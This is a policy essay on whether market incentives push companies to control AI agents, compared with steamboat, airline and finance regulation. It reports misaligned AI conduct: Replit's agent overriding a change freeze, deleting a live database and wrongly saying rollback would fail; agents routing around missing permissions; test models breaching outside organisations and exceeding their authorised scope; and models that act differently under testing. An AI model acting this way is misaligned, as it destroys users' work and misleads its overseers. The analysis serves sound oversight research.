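Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that companies would stop approving each action an agent takes and keep cheaper forms of control. The first part is coming true in software development, but the second is less certain. In EY's survey, 52% of organisations monitored most or all of their agents live, and 65% said they could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access. About a third did not claim to have even this ability, though it costs far less than a team of reviewers and a company that expected to pay for its agents' errors would surely want it.

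## How companies acted after their AI systems went wrong

If costly errors keep businesses careful, a company should tighten its control of AI after an error it has to pay for, and tighten it less after one that somebody else pays for. Surveys can't test this well because they seldom record what went wrong or who lost money. Individual cases offer a partial test. At Replit, Air Canada and Amazon, the company or its customers bore the loss. American health insurers face lawsuits over decisions that cost patients money or denied them care. The leading AI developers also harmed outsiders, when each had rivals close behind.

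### A deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building software with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent to show him every change before making it. The agent deleted his live database anyway, then wrongly told him that a rollback wouldn't work. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data himself.

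Most of the harm fell on Lemkin, who lost time and had his work disrupted. He posted screenshots on X, where Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that such a deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". According to SFist (2025), Masad offered him a refund and announced immediate fixes. Replit began to separate test databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and developed a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. A Replit spokesperson said in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) that the agent now searches the company's documentation before advising users about recovery.

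None of these fixes requires a person to approve every action. Lemkin had already asked for that, but the agent could ignore his request because it was only an instruction. An agent without access to the live database can't delete it, whatever its instructions. The separation is also cheap, because Replit pays to build it once and almost nothing per action after that.

Replit's response is a strong example for Narayanan and Kapoor of a company acting quickly for commercial reasons, since no court or regulator took part. But separating test data from live data was good practice long before AI agents, and Replit had sold its agent without enforcing that separation. Its customers would have struggled to notice this before something went wrong. Lemkin's posts also attracted press coverage, which a less prominent customer's posts might not have.

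Other companies now sell ways to undo an agent's mistakes. In August 2025, the security company Rubrik released a "rewind" tool that can restore a customer's systems from snapshots it has taken. Devvret Rishi, who runs Rubrik's AI business, told IT Brew that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's own systems are harder to reverse. Companies still have to prevent mistakes in those actions.

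### The price of a chatbot's promise

Air Canada changed its position only because a customer, Moffatt, took it to a tribunal. He booked his flight in November 2022, and the tribunal ruled 15 months later in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024). It held that the airline owed its chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Mondaq reports damages of C$650.88, roughly the difference between the fare Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare.

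The case is famous for the argument that Air Canada's chatbot was a separate legal entity. That wording is the tribunal's summary of the airline's position and may not be the airline's own, since the passage quoted by Law360 begins "In effect, Air Canada suggests". Air Canada also argued that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure for requesting the fare.

An award of this size gives an airline little reason to supervise a chatbot. If one misled passenger in 50 brought a claim and won the same amount, the airline would pay an average of about C$13 per error, or 2% of the harm. Bad publicity and legal fees probably cost Air Canada more than the award did. The tribunal's reasoning may matter more than the sum, because the tribunal based its decision on whether the airline had taken reasonable care. A company that regularly tests its chatbot's answers against its own policies has a better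 defence, so the ruling rewards control as well as punishing errors, though it left the airline to choose which controls to use.

### Second approvals at Amazon

Amazon is the clearest case of a large company restoring human sign-off, though it disputes much of the press coverage. In December 2025, a disruption hit a spending tracker used by customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business. The Financial Times linked the disruption to Kiro, an AI coding tool, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (2026). Employees told the newspaper that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them. The engineers involved had not needed a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

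Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, which it said could have caused the same problem with any tool. It described the disruption as extremely limited and added several safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access" (access to live systems). The Stack pointed out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an AI agent.

Amazon's shopping website had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but the reference was deleted before the meeting about them. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, wrote that the company had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI and that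 it would introduce "controlled friction" into changes to the most important parts of the site. NDTV described the plan as a 90-day reset, and Treadwell called the new practices temporary.

The press and Amazon differ on several points:

| Point in dispute | Press reports | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| AWS disruptions linked to AI tools | Two within a few months | One; the claim of a second is false |
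| AI's part in the March outages | AI-assisted changes were one factor in a pattern of incidents | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| Approval by senior engineers | Required for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers | Not required |

*'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026), the source for the last row, gives both the Financial Times's report and Amazon's denial. By Amazon's own account, AI played some part in March, because an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still says that the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems let a user's error spread further than it should have.

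Calling the failures user error puts the engineers in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, although Amazon accepted part of the blame by admitting its systems had let the error spread. The two causes also need different remedies. A colleague may catch the mistake when an engineer trusts a bad answer, but stopping one mistake from spreading through a system requires technical limits.

Nobody outside Amazon is known to have ordered any of these changes. The company loses sales whenever customers can't check out, so it bears a large share of the harm, and the review rule therefore favours a second approval for risky changes. Customers can't have forced the change after the December disruption, since Amazon says none of them asked about it. The extra approvals came when Amazon had fewer people to do the reviewing, because it had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October.

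Amazon has not embraced human approval in general. In June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice president in its security division, said that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports that he prefers to give each agent its own identity, log on whose behalf it acted, and keep the person who deployed it responsible. Amazon also bans destructive actions outright, caps each agent's privileges and adjusts permissions to the task.

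Brandwine's account of how agents fail resembles Lemkin's experience. An agent told to upgrade a database may decide to delete and recreate it. If it lacks permission to delete, it looks for another way to do the same thing, so relying on permissions alone is risky. Amazon got better results when it also explained to the agent why the action was harmful.

AWS's customer guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, likewise recommends pausing agents only for high-risk decisions, on the grounds that reviewing everything leads to rubber-stamping. So Amazon restored a second approval where a mistake could take down a live system, and argued against requiring one elsewhere. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, at a company whose outages are very expensive and whose engineers are unusually skilled.

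### Insurers that save money on a denial

A health insurer, by contrast, can gain from its errors. If it wrongly refuses to pay for a nursing home stay, the patient leaves early or pays the bill, and the insurer saves money. Suppose it saves $5,000. A reviewer who reverses the refusal costs the insurer that $5,000 plus the cost of her time, so the review rule would never favour hiring her. Only appeals, lawsuits, regulators or the loss of customers can make such an error expensive for the insurer.

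The best-documented dispute concerns nH Predict, software that forecasts how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth Group uses it in Medicare Advantage, a programme in which private insurers provide older Americans' federal health benefits. Patients and their families, led by the estate of Gene Lokken, sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used the software in place of doctors to deny stays in skilled nursing facilities.

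The health news site STAT had reported on internal documents in which managers set a target for clinical staff. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the target was to keep patients' stays within 1% of the number of days the software projected. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. Staff would have almost no room to disagree with the software if the target applied to each patient, and more if it applied to an average over many patients.

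UnitedHealth Group says the software is a guide and denies that it makes decisions. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes two groups of staff at naviHealth, the subsidiary that handles these cases. About 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals) may approve care but may not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who review each patient's records and are the only staff who can deny care.

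This form of human control is well designed in principle, because it requires a doctor's judgement at the point where an error would hurt the patient. The main question in the lawsuit is whether the doctors and coordinators exercised that judgement. The radiologists in the experiments followed wrong advice even though they had no reason to want it to be right, and staff whose managers measure them against a forecast have an additional reason to agree with it.

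Federal law blocked several of the patients' claims. Their contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. A written promise of human control can give customers grounds to sue, so the ruling may encourage other insurers to promise less.

In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to 2017 (*Order*, 2026). They cover the software's purpose, the savings expected from buying naviHealth, the incentives of the staff who recommend care, and the work of the company's internal AI Review Board, but not the source code. UnitedHealth had until April 29 to comply, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*. The documents could settle whether the doctors' reviews were independent, which neither side's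 public statements can do.

The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the additional denials were wrong. It also can't isolate the software's effect, because the software arrived together with a new organisation and new procedures.

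The case remains undecided. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, 2026), filed in August, the patients seek damages for overpaying for insurance that was worth less than promised. This approach would probably spare each patient from having to prove that her care was necessary. UnitedHealth wants to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally protects prices filed with a regulator, but the patients say it is too late. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. The case should be ready for trial around December 2027.

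By then, more than eight years will have passed since naviHealth began using the software on UnitedHealth's members. A manager who has to meet this year's budget may give little weight to damages that distant. The court has so far ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents but has not ordered it to change how it decides claims. The company maintains that doctors already make every denial.

Doctors can sign off on denials with almost no review, as a dispute over Cigna, another insurer, shows. The ProPublica news article *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported that software picked out claims whose diagnosis didn't match a list of approved reasons for a test, and doctors then rejected them in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds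 on each.

Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours signing the denials, or 1.2 seconds on each. At an assumed $200 an hour, each denial cost the company about seven cents to sign. Cigna replied that the software was a simple sorting tool and not AI, that it sped up payment of routine claims, and that the reviews came after treatment and so didn't deny anybody care, though a denial could still leave a patient with the bill. Even if Cigna is right about the software, nobody can weigh a patient's medical records in 1.2 seconds, and a rule that only requires a doctor to sign wouldn't prevent such a system.

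Patients have sued Cigna in California, and others have sued Humana in Kentucky over its use of AI in Medicare Advantage. In May 2025, Georgetown Law, which tracks health lawsuits, listed both cases as still at the written-argument stage.

### Developers with rivals close behind

Anthropic weakened a promise about control before its most serious known incidents. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules it writes for itself, had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change matches the racing model, in which the size of a leader's lead limits how much safety it can maintain.

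In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

Both developers then stopped some of their work. The first two rows below come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and the others come from reports by the Press Trust of India and Reuters.

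| Announced or reported in 2026 | Developer | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Some of the training that prepares its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier kinds of training | Several weeks for the training |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with software tools | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
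| 28 September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinitely |

Narayanan and Kapoor can read these pauses as a response to market incentives. Each company gave up valuable time, though no regulator is known to have ordered it to. The best evidence is OpenAI's shelved release, since its internal tests had found that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. Few businesses would want an agent that goes beyond its instructions, so holding the model back made commercial sense. The decision was also easier because OpenAI had started to release an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

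The leaders of both companies, however, said they needed others to act too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. Reuters reported that OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules three days before Amodei's essay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, a competitor, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security.

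These requests don't prove that the companies are trapped. A leading developer may also welcome rules that smaller rivals would find expensive, and it risks little by asking for a slowdown that is unlikely to happen. But Anthropic had already acted on the same reasoning in February, when it made its willingness to pause depend on its lead over competitors. That decision did some harm to its reputation for caution, which makes it more believable that the companies are trapped.

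The two readings fit different decisions. Both companies stopped for a few weeks to repair a fault that had publicly embarrassed them. Neither has committed to developing AI more slowly while competitors continue, which their leaders say requires coordination. Market incentives may therefore be enough to make a developer fix a fault after an accident, but too weak to make it wait until it can rule out another.

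Even the short pauses are an imperfect test of market incentives, because government officials were also watching the industry. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, had been investigating it for weeks before the inquiry became public in September, according to Axios. OpenAI and Anthropic may have feared new rules or lawsuits more than losing customers.

### Failures that nobody hears about

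All these cases became public because somebody had a reason to publicise them. Lemkin posted his screenshots, Moffatt pursued a claim worth a few hundred dollars, and reporters at the Financial Times and STAT heard from employees or obtained documents. Customers didn't ask Amazon about its December disruption, so the public might never have heard of it without the Financial Times. Nearly every organisation in EY's survey had had an issue or near miss with an agent, so the known cases must be a tiny fraction of the total.

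Successes are even harder to find. IT Brew describes a consultant, CJ Combs, who set up an agent to process job-completion forms for a cleaning company. He realised it might overwrite a good record and affect what people were paid, so he added a second agent that holds new records in a temporary store. No disaster followed, so the episode would not appear in any list of AI incidents. It became public only because a reporter asked him about reversible mistakes.

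Existing accounts can be wrong. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a machine-written entry in an international database, refers to permanent data loss, but Lemkin recovered his data. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* presents Amazon's senior-engineer reviews as fact, but Amazon denies that they exist. A count of incidents or new safeguards based on such summaries would include some that never happened.

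Published cases probably make companies look more responsive than they usually are. Once a failure makes the news, it damages the company's reputation even if outsiders suffered the original loss, so the company has a reason to announce a fix. It has much less reason to act on a failure that stays private. The difference is probably greatest when the victims don't know that software played any part in the decision.

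## What other industries did before and after regulation

The record of AI failures covers only a few years, so older industries offer a longer test of what markets achieve by themselves. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor list several industries in which American companies once competed by neglecting safety: steamboats, mining, meatpacking, garment-making and early aviation. They write that "the race goes away" once regulation makes companies bear the costs of poor safety. Detailed figures exist for steamboats, and they support only part of this account.

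### Why steamboats kept exploding

Most boiler explosions on the Mississippi and its tributaries happened at or near a dock. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, explain why. Crews kept the fire burning during a stop because building up steam again took time. But the pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat did. The water level fell, and the fire weakened the exposed metal.

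Speed attracted steamboat passengers, who couldn't inspect the boilers. The *Moselle* held the speed record from Cincinnati to St Louis when all four of its boilers exploded in April 1838. About 150 of the 260 to 280 passengers died or went missing, according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note that draws lessons for AI.

Steamboat owners had several reasons to do little about boiler explosions. Nobody was sure why boilers exploded, and one popular theory held that the water inside turned into explosive hydrogen. Experiments at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia disproved this in the 1830s, but few people on the rivers read the results. Many owners had too little money to pay damages, and victims seldom sued. In 1840, groups of five or more people owned nearly a third of the boats, so each person in those groups got only a small part of the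 benefit from training and supervising the crew. Insurers might have insisted on safer boilers, but by 1842 they had stopped covering losses from explosions (Mashaw, 2008).

### The laws of 1838 and 1852

The U.S. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in July 1838. Local judges appointed inspectors, who had to be "skilled and competent", but the law didn't define a safe boiler. The owner paid the inspector five dollars. According to Mashaw, a boat passed through many districts, so its captain could choose the most lenient inspector, and inspectors competed for the fees.

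The 1838 law relied heavily on liability. It treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, and it exposed careless crew members to manslaughter charges. In principle, this made owners bear more of the harm. But prosecutors brought only 18 cases in ten years and won nine convictions, and six of those convicted had their penalties reduced or cancelled. Boat operators and port officials told the federal Commissioner of Patents that the negligence rule had driven responsible owners out of the business. That is plausible, since owners who could not be made to pay damages had less to fear from the rule.

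The U.S. Congress passed the second law in August 1852, 33 days after the wreck of the *Henry Clay*, which was racing another boat when at least 70 people died. A passenger steamer could not get its papers until it met the law's requirements. Inspectors received salaries instead of fees and could arrive without notice. They had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working limit. They also licensed pilots and engineers. An inspector in one district could no longer relax a repair order issued in another.

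The 1852 law made safety a condition of carrying passengers, much as California does for robotaxis. It did little to make owners pay for deaths, because Congress also removed the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence.

### Deaths before and after

The table is calculated from the yearly accident rates and traffic estimates that Langlois and colleagues give for the western rivers. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

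| Period | Person-miles | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838 | 3.5 billion | 90 | 940 | 265 |
| 1839–1852 | 16.9 billion | 151 | 1,560 | 92 |
| 1853–1860 | 20.8 billion | 47 | 580 | 28 |

The death rate fell by about two thirds between the first two periods, before there was any effective inspection. This is the best evidence here that market forces can improve safety. Builders replaced cast iron with wrought iron in parts of the boiler, and owners adopted a separate pump that kept running at the dock. But traffic grew nearly fivefold, so the number of deaths still rose.

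Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect of the 1838 law. After the 1852 law, explosions were about 65% less frequent than expected from their other variables. If the earlier pattern had continued, there would have been about 130 explosions from 1853 to 1860 instead of 47. The difference shrank over time because boats would have become safer even without the law. Still, the rate they project for 1860 without the law is higher than the actual rate in 1853. On these estimates, the industry would have taken at least seven more years to reach the 1853 level of safety without inspection.

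The federal government also contributed to the earlier progress. It paid for the Franklin Institute's experiments, and in 1849 it printed 10,000 copies of a report that summarised them. Langlois and colleagues suggest that this research may have done more for safety than regulation did, though their statistical model doesn't measure the research's effect.

There are several reasons to treat the figures with caution:

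- The new pumps spread just before 1852, so they may explain some of the improvement that the model attributes to the law.
- The death counts are uncertain. After the steamer *Reindeer* had an accident in 1854, inspectors counted 38 dead and a newspaper 46, according to US Deadly Events.
- *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, puts the deaths from seven explosions in the eight months before the law at more than 700. Langlois and colleagues' figures imply about 240 for all of 1852. They cover only the western rivers, which may explain part of the difference.

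People at the time disagreed too. A letter in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* claimed that no passengers had died on the Mississippi system in the law's first seven months. The magazine's *Steamboat Accidents* replied, in effect, that accidents had continued elsewhere, including one on the Hudson that killed seven people although the boat's engineer was cautious and experienced.

Boiler explosions caused only about 125 of the 474 steamboat deaths that Scientific American listed for 1860. One collision on Lake Michigan killed 300.

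The table also ends before the worst disaster. In April 1865, the steamboat *Sultana*, badly overloaded with more than 2,400 people and fitted with a poorly repaired boiler, exploded near Memphis. Over 1,700 died, about three times as many as in all the explosions on the western rivers from 1853 to 1860. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* blames corruption and uneven local enforcement. Congress responded in 1871 by creating a central inspection service that could limit passenger numbers.

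Some steamboat owners welcomed regulation. Western owners wanted the government to pay for inspections, and owners also supported licences for engineers. Langlois and colleagues think the owners may have wanted to stop rivals from saving money by hiring unqualified engineers. If so, some owners wanted better crews but couldn't afford them while competitors hired unqualified engineers, which is the kind of race Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

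### Harm that customers never see

In mines and garment factories, the victims were mostly workers. A shirt made in a factory with locked exits looks like any other, so buyers have no reason to pay more for one made in a safer factory. In 1911, a fire at the Triangle garment factory in New York killed 146 people. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, says early factories created dangers that neither workers nor managers were prepared for.

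Regulation didn't always end the problem. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* counts the federal food and meat laws of 1906 and the steamboat laws among those that failed to prevent the harms they targeted. Narayanan and Kapoor's list includes only industries that ended up needing regulation, and leaves out any that became safe without new laws, so it can't show how often markets fail.

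### What investors charge for an accident

Economists can measure the market's penalty for an accident with an event study, which compares the company's share price after the accident with the price they would have expected without it. The difference is an estimate of what investors think the accident will cost the company.

| Event | Whose shares | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Airline crashes in general | The airline's | $4.5 million |
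| Crashes caused by pilot error | The airline's | $7.3 million, or 2.4% |
| Other crashes, in the same study | The airline's | None detected |
| Crashes that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure | The manufacturer's | $21.3 million |

Insurance covers most of an airline's direct costs after a crash, so the main market penalty has to come from lost passengers. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) found little or no loss of demand from crashes before the United States deregulated air fares and routes in 1978, and only weak signs of one afterwards. The fall in the airline's share value was statistically significant but small compared with the accident's total cost to society. In a crash that killed 100 people, that fall would come to $45,000 per death.

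Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, estimate that the temporary loss of demand costs an average-sized airline about $40 million in revenue. The loss of profit would be smaller.

The figures for pilot error come from research described in the policy magazine *Regulation* (1987). They support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that tracing the cause matters, because investors punished the airline only when its own staff were at fault. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, likewise found that lawsuits and regulation couldn't explain all of the manufacturers' loss, so some of it came from the market. However, Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, attributed the large movements they found in airline shares after accidents to short-term trading, which gives an airline no direct reason to become safer.

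All of these studies covered markets with safety regulation. Passengers may have kept flying because they trusted the government to ground a dangerous airline. Share prices also react only to news, so if investors expected an airline to have an occasional crash, its share price already reflected some of the penalty before a crash happened.

Evidence from product recalls is also disputed. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) found that shareholders of drug and car companies lost much more than the direct cost of replacing or repairing the products, which would be a strong market penalty. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls and found little evidence of a significant loss. The drug results may be more reliable, since a dangerous medicine probably damages a company's reputation more than a routine car repair does.

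### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had inadequate controls even though its own money was at risk. Before trading began on 1 August 2012, it had installed new software on only seven of its eight servers. Old code on the eighth then kept sending out orders because it did not track whether customers' requests had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight sent millions of orders while handling 212 customer requests, and lost more than $460 million.

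The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, described the failure in a 2013 order against the firm. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The main tool for tracking the firm's positions had no automatic alerts, so it depended on somebody watching it. Staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new software from the seven good servers.

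The SEC had already adopted its market access rule in November 2010 to prevent this kind of accident. The rule requires brokers to have automatic checks that block erroneous orders and orders beyond a preset limit. Knight paid $12 million for breaking it, less than 3% of what it had lost in the accident.

A stronger incentive would hardly have helped. If an automatic limit had cost Knight $1 million a year, it would have been worth buying if the yearly chance of such a loss was above about one in 460. Knight's managers apparently either didn't see the risk or thought their controls would contain it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the market did punish the firm, which needed a $400 million rescue within days and merged with a rival the following year. Competitors then had good reason to check their own systems. But market discipline of this kind works only after the loss, and it would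 have done little for the victims if the money had belonged to someone else.

### Why social media is different

Social media companies can afford to pay for the harm they cause, but that harm is much harder to trace than harm from a car or aircraft crash. Narayanan and Kapoor note that research on the effects of recommendation algorithms, which choose what each user sees, remains inconclusive. TikTok's success pressured its competitors to rely more on these algorithms.

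An example shows why this weakens the incentive. Suppose a feed raises the share of its teenage users who develop depression from 10% to 11%. Among 100,000 users, 11,000 become depressed, including 1,000 who would otherwise have stayed well. Each of the 11,000 could show only a one in 11 chance that the feed caused their depression. Without other evidence, that would be far too weak to win an ordinary lawsuit, even though the total harm is large.

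Time may explain part of the difference too. Narayanan and Kapoor note that society has had more than a century to develop expectations about transport safety, and that people didn't hold the first carmakers responsible for safety. Social media companies may therefore face stronger incentives once standards develop, but standards will be hard to write while researchers still disagree about the harm.

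### How far the history applies to AI

Companies bear the cost of an accident most directly when people can see the harm, trace its cause and collect compensation from somebody able to pay.

| Case | Visible harm? | Traceable cause? | Party able to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat explosions | Yes | To the boat, but often not to the fault | Often not |
| Airline crashes | Yes | Usually | Yes, mainly through insurers |
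| Knight Capital | Yes | Yes | Yes, though it needed a rescue |
| Social media | Disputed | Rarely | Yes |

Some uses of AI agents meet all three conditions. If an agent deletes a customer's database, the customer notices, logs can show what the agent did, and the vendor can often pay. An agent that gives thousands of borrowers slightly worse advice is more like a social media feed. Knight's loss shows that meeting all three conditions may still not be enough if managers don't foresee the failure.

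Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* argues that effective rules have dealt with a technology's effects rather than the technology itself. Its example is the railways, where governments regulated fares and workers' safety but not tracks and switches. The steamboat laws are a counterexample, because the one that worked specified the iron, the valves and the pressure. But Congress could also get such details wrong, as in 1838, when it required iron rods or chains to connect a boat's rudder to its wheel. It dropped the rule five years later because the rods and chains made boats harder to steer.

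Boilers were also easier to regulate than AI agents are. The basic design of the western steamboat engine had settled by the end of the 1830s, so rules written in 1852 suited existing boats. AI developers now replace their models within months. Inspectors could also find a weak boiler by raising the water pressure, whereas some AI models can behave differently because they are being tested.

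## When policy should reinforce the incentives

A government that wants companies to take more care with AI can make them pay for the harm they cause, or it can tell them in advance which precautions to take. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four tests for choosing between liability and regulation:

1. Who knows more about the risk? If companies do, liability works better, because it lets them choose their own precautions.
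2. Can the company pay for the harm? If not, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak, and regulation has the advantage.
3. Could the company escape a lawsuit? Regulation has the advantage if victims can't trace the harm, or if each of them loses too little to go to court.
4. Which system costs less to run?

Liability is often cheaper to enforce than regulation because courts act only after somebody gets hurt, while regulators normally check compliance whether or not any harm has occurred (Shavell 2012, *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*). But each lawsuit is expensive. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive.

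Shavell devised the tests long before any of the systems in the table existed, so applying them takes some judgement.

| System | Who knows the risk better? | Can the company pay? | Can it escape a lawsuit? | Which costs less to run? | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that pays a firm's invoices | The firm | Usually, as most errors are small | Rarely, as unpaid suppliers complain | Liability: there are too many offices to inspect | Liability |
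| Robotaxi | The company | Yes, if its owner is as rich as Alphabet | Rarely after a crash, usually after a near miss | Regulation is affordable: there are few companies | Both |
| Insurer's system for denying care | The insurer | Yes | Often, as patients may not know that software played a part | Regulation: checking a sample of denials is cheaper than thousands of lawsuits | Both, but mainly regulation |
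| Developer of the most capable AI models | The developer, though nobody knows the odds of a disaster | Not after a catastrophe | Sometimes, as the harm may be hard to trace | Regulation is affordable, but expert inspectors are scarce | Both, but mainly regulation |

Companies know more than officials about all four systems, so the case for regulation depends mostly on whether companies can pay damages and whether victims can sue. The case is weakest for the invoice agent, because the firm that uses it is often the victim of its mistakes. It is much stronger for the denial system, because the insurer saves money when the system wrongly refuses a claim, and few patients can prove what happened.

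### Using liability and regulation together

Governments don't have to choose only one. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, compares each method alone with the two combined. A company that faces only liability chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident, q is the chance that the victim sues, h is the harm and y is the company's assets. The company spends too little on care if victims don't always sue or if the harm exceeds its assets. A regulator avoids both problems by making care compulsory, but it can't see how dangerous each company is, so it has to set one standard for all of them.

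Suppose half of all companies could cause $100,000 of harm in an accident and the other half could cause $4.9 million. All of them can pay for the harm they cause, but only one victim in four sues. The chance of an accident is 4% if a company spends nothing on precautions and 2% if it spends $1,000. In general, it is 4%/(1 + x) if the company spends x thousand dollars.

| Policy | Care by safer companies | Care by more dangerous companies | Average cost of care and accidents |
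|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $1,000 | $13,000 | $15,000 |
| Liability alone | $0 | $6,000 | $19,000 |
| Regulation alone | $9,000 | $9,000 | $19,000 |
| Both | $1,000 | $6,000 | $18,500 |

Each method alone costs society $19,000 per company in this example. Using both costs slightly less, and the regulator can cut its standard from $9,000 to $1,000 because liability already makes the dangerous companies spend $6,000. Shavell proves this result more generally. Liability alone is best only if victims always sue and companies can always pay. Regulation alone is enough if the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to add anything. In other cases, the best policy uses both and typically sets a lower standard than regulation alone would.

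In an extension of the model, the regulator knows about a danger that companies underestimate, and a compulsory standard corrects their mistake. Such a standard might have helped Knight Capital's managers if they had complied with it.

### Making companies pay

Liability increases the company's share of the harm, which is s in the review rule. It can change what a company does even if the company bears only part of the harm. With the original figures, the telephone company will keep its clerk if it bears more than half of the harm.

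The European Union's new Product Liability Directive increases that share for some harms. According to Inside Privacy, it makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault, and it covers AI and other software. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) adds that an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that, to help claimants, courts can presume that a product was defective or caused the damage if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. Courts can also order a company to present its evidence in an understandable form.

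The directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that older products stay under the old rules, but that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. Developers often update AI models, so many existing products could soon fall under the new rules.

National governments were slow to write the directive into law. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, while 12 other countries had drafts and five had made no known public progress. Countries may also differ on a defence that matters a great deal for AI. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Finland excludes this defence, but Germany keeps it, so an AI developer there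 could argue that no existing test would have revealed how its model would behave.

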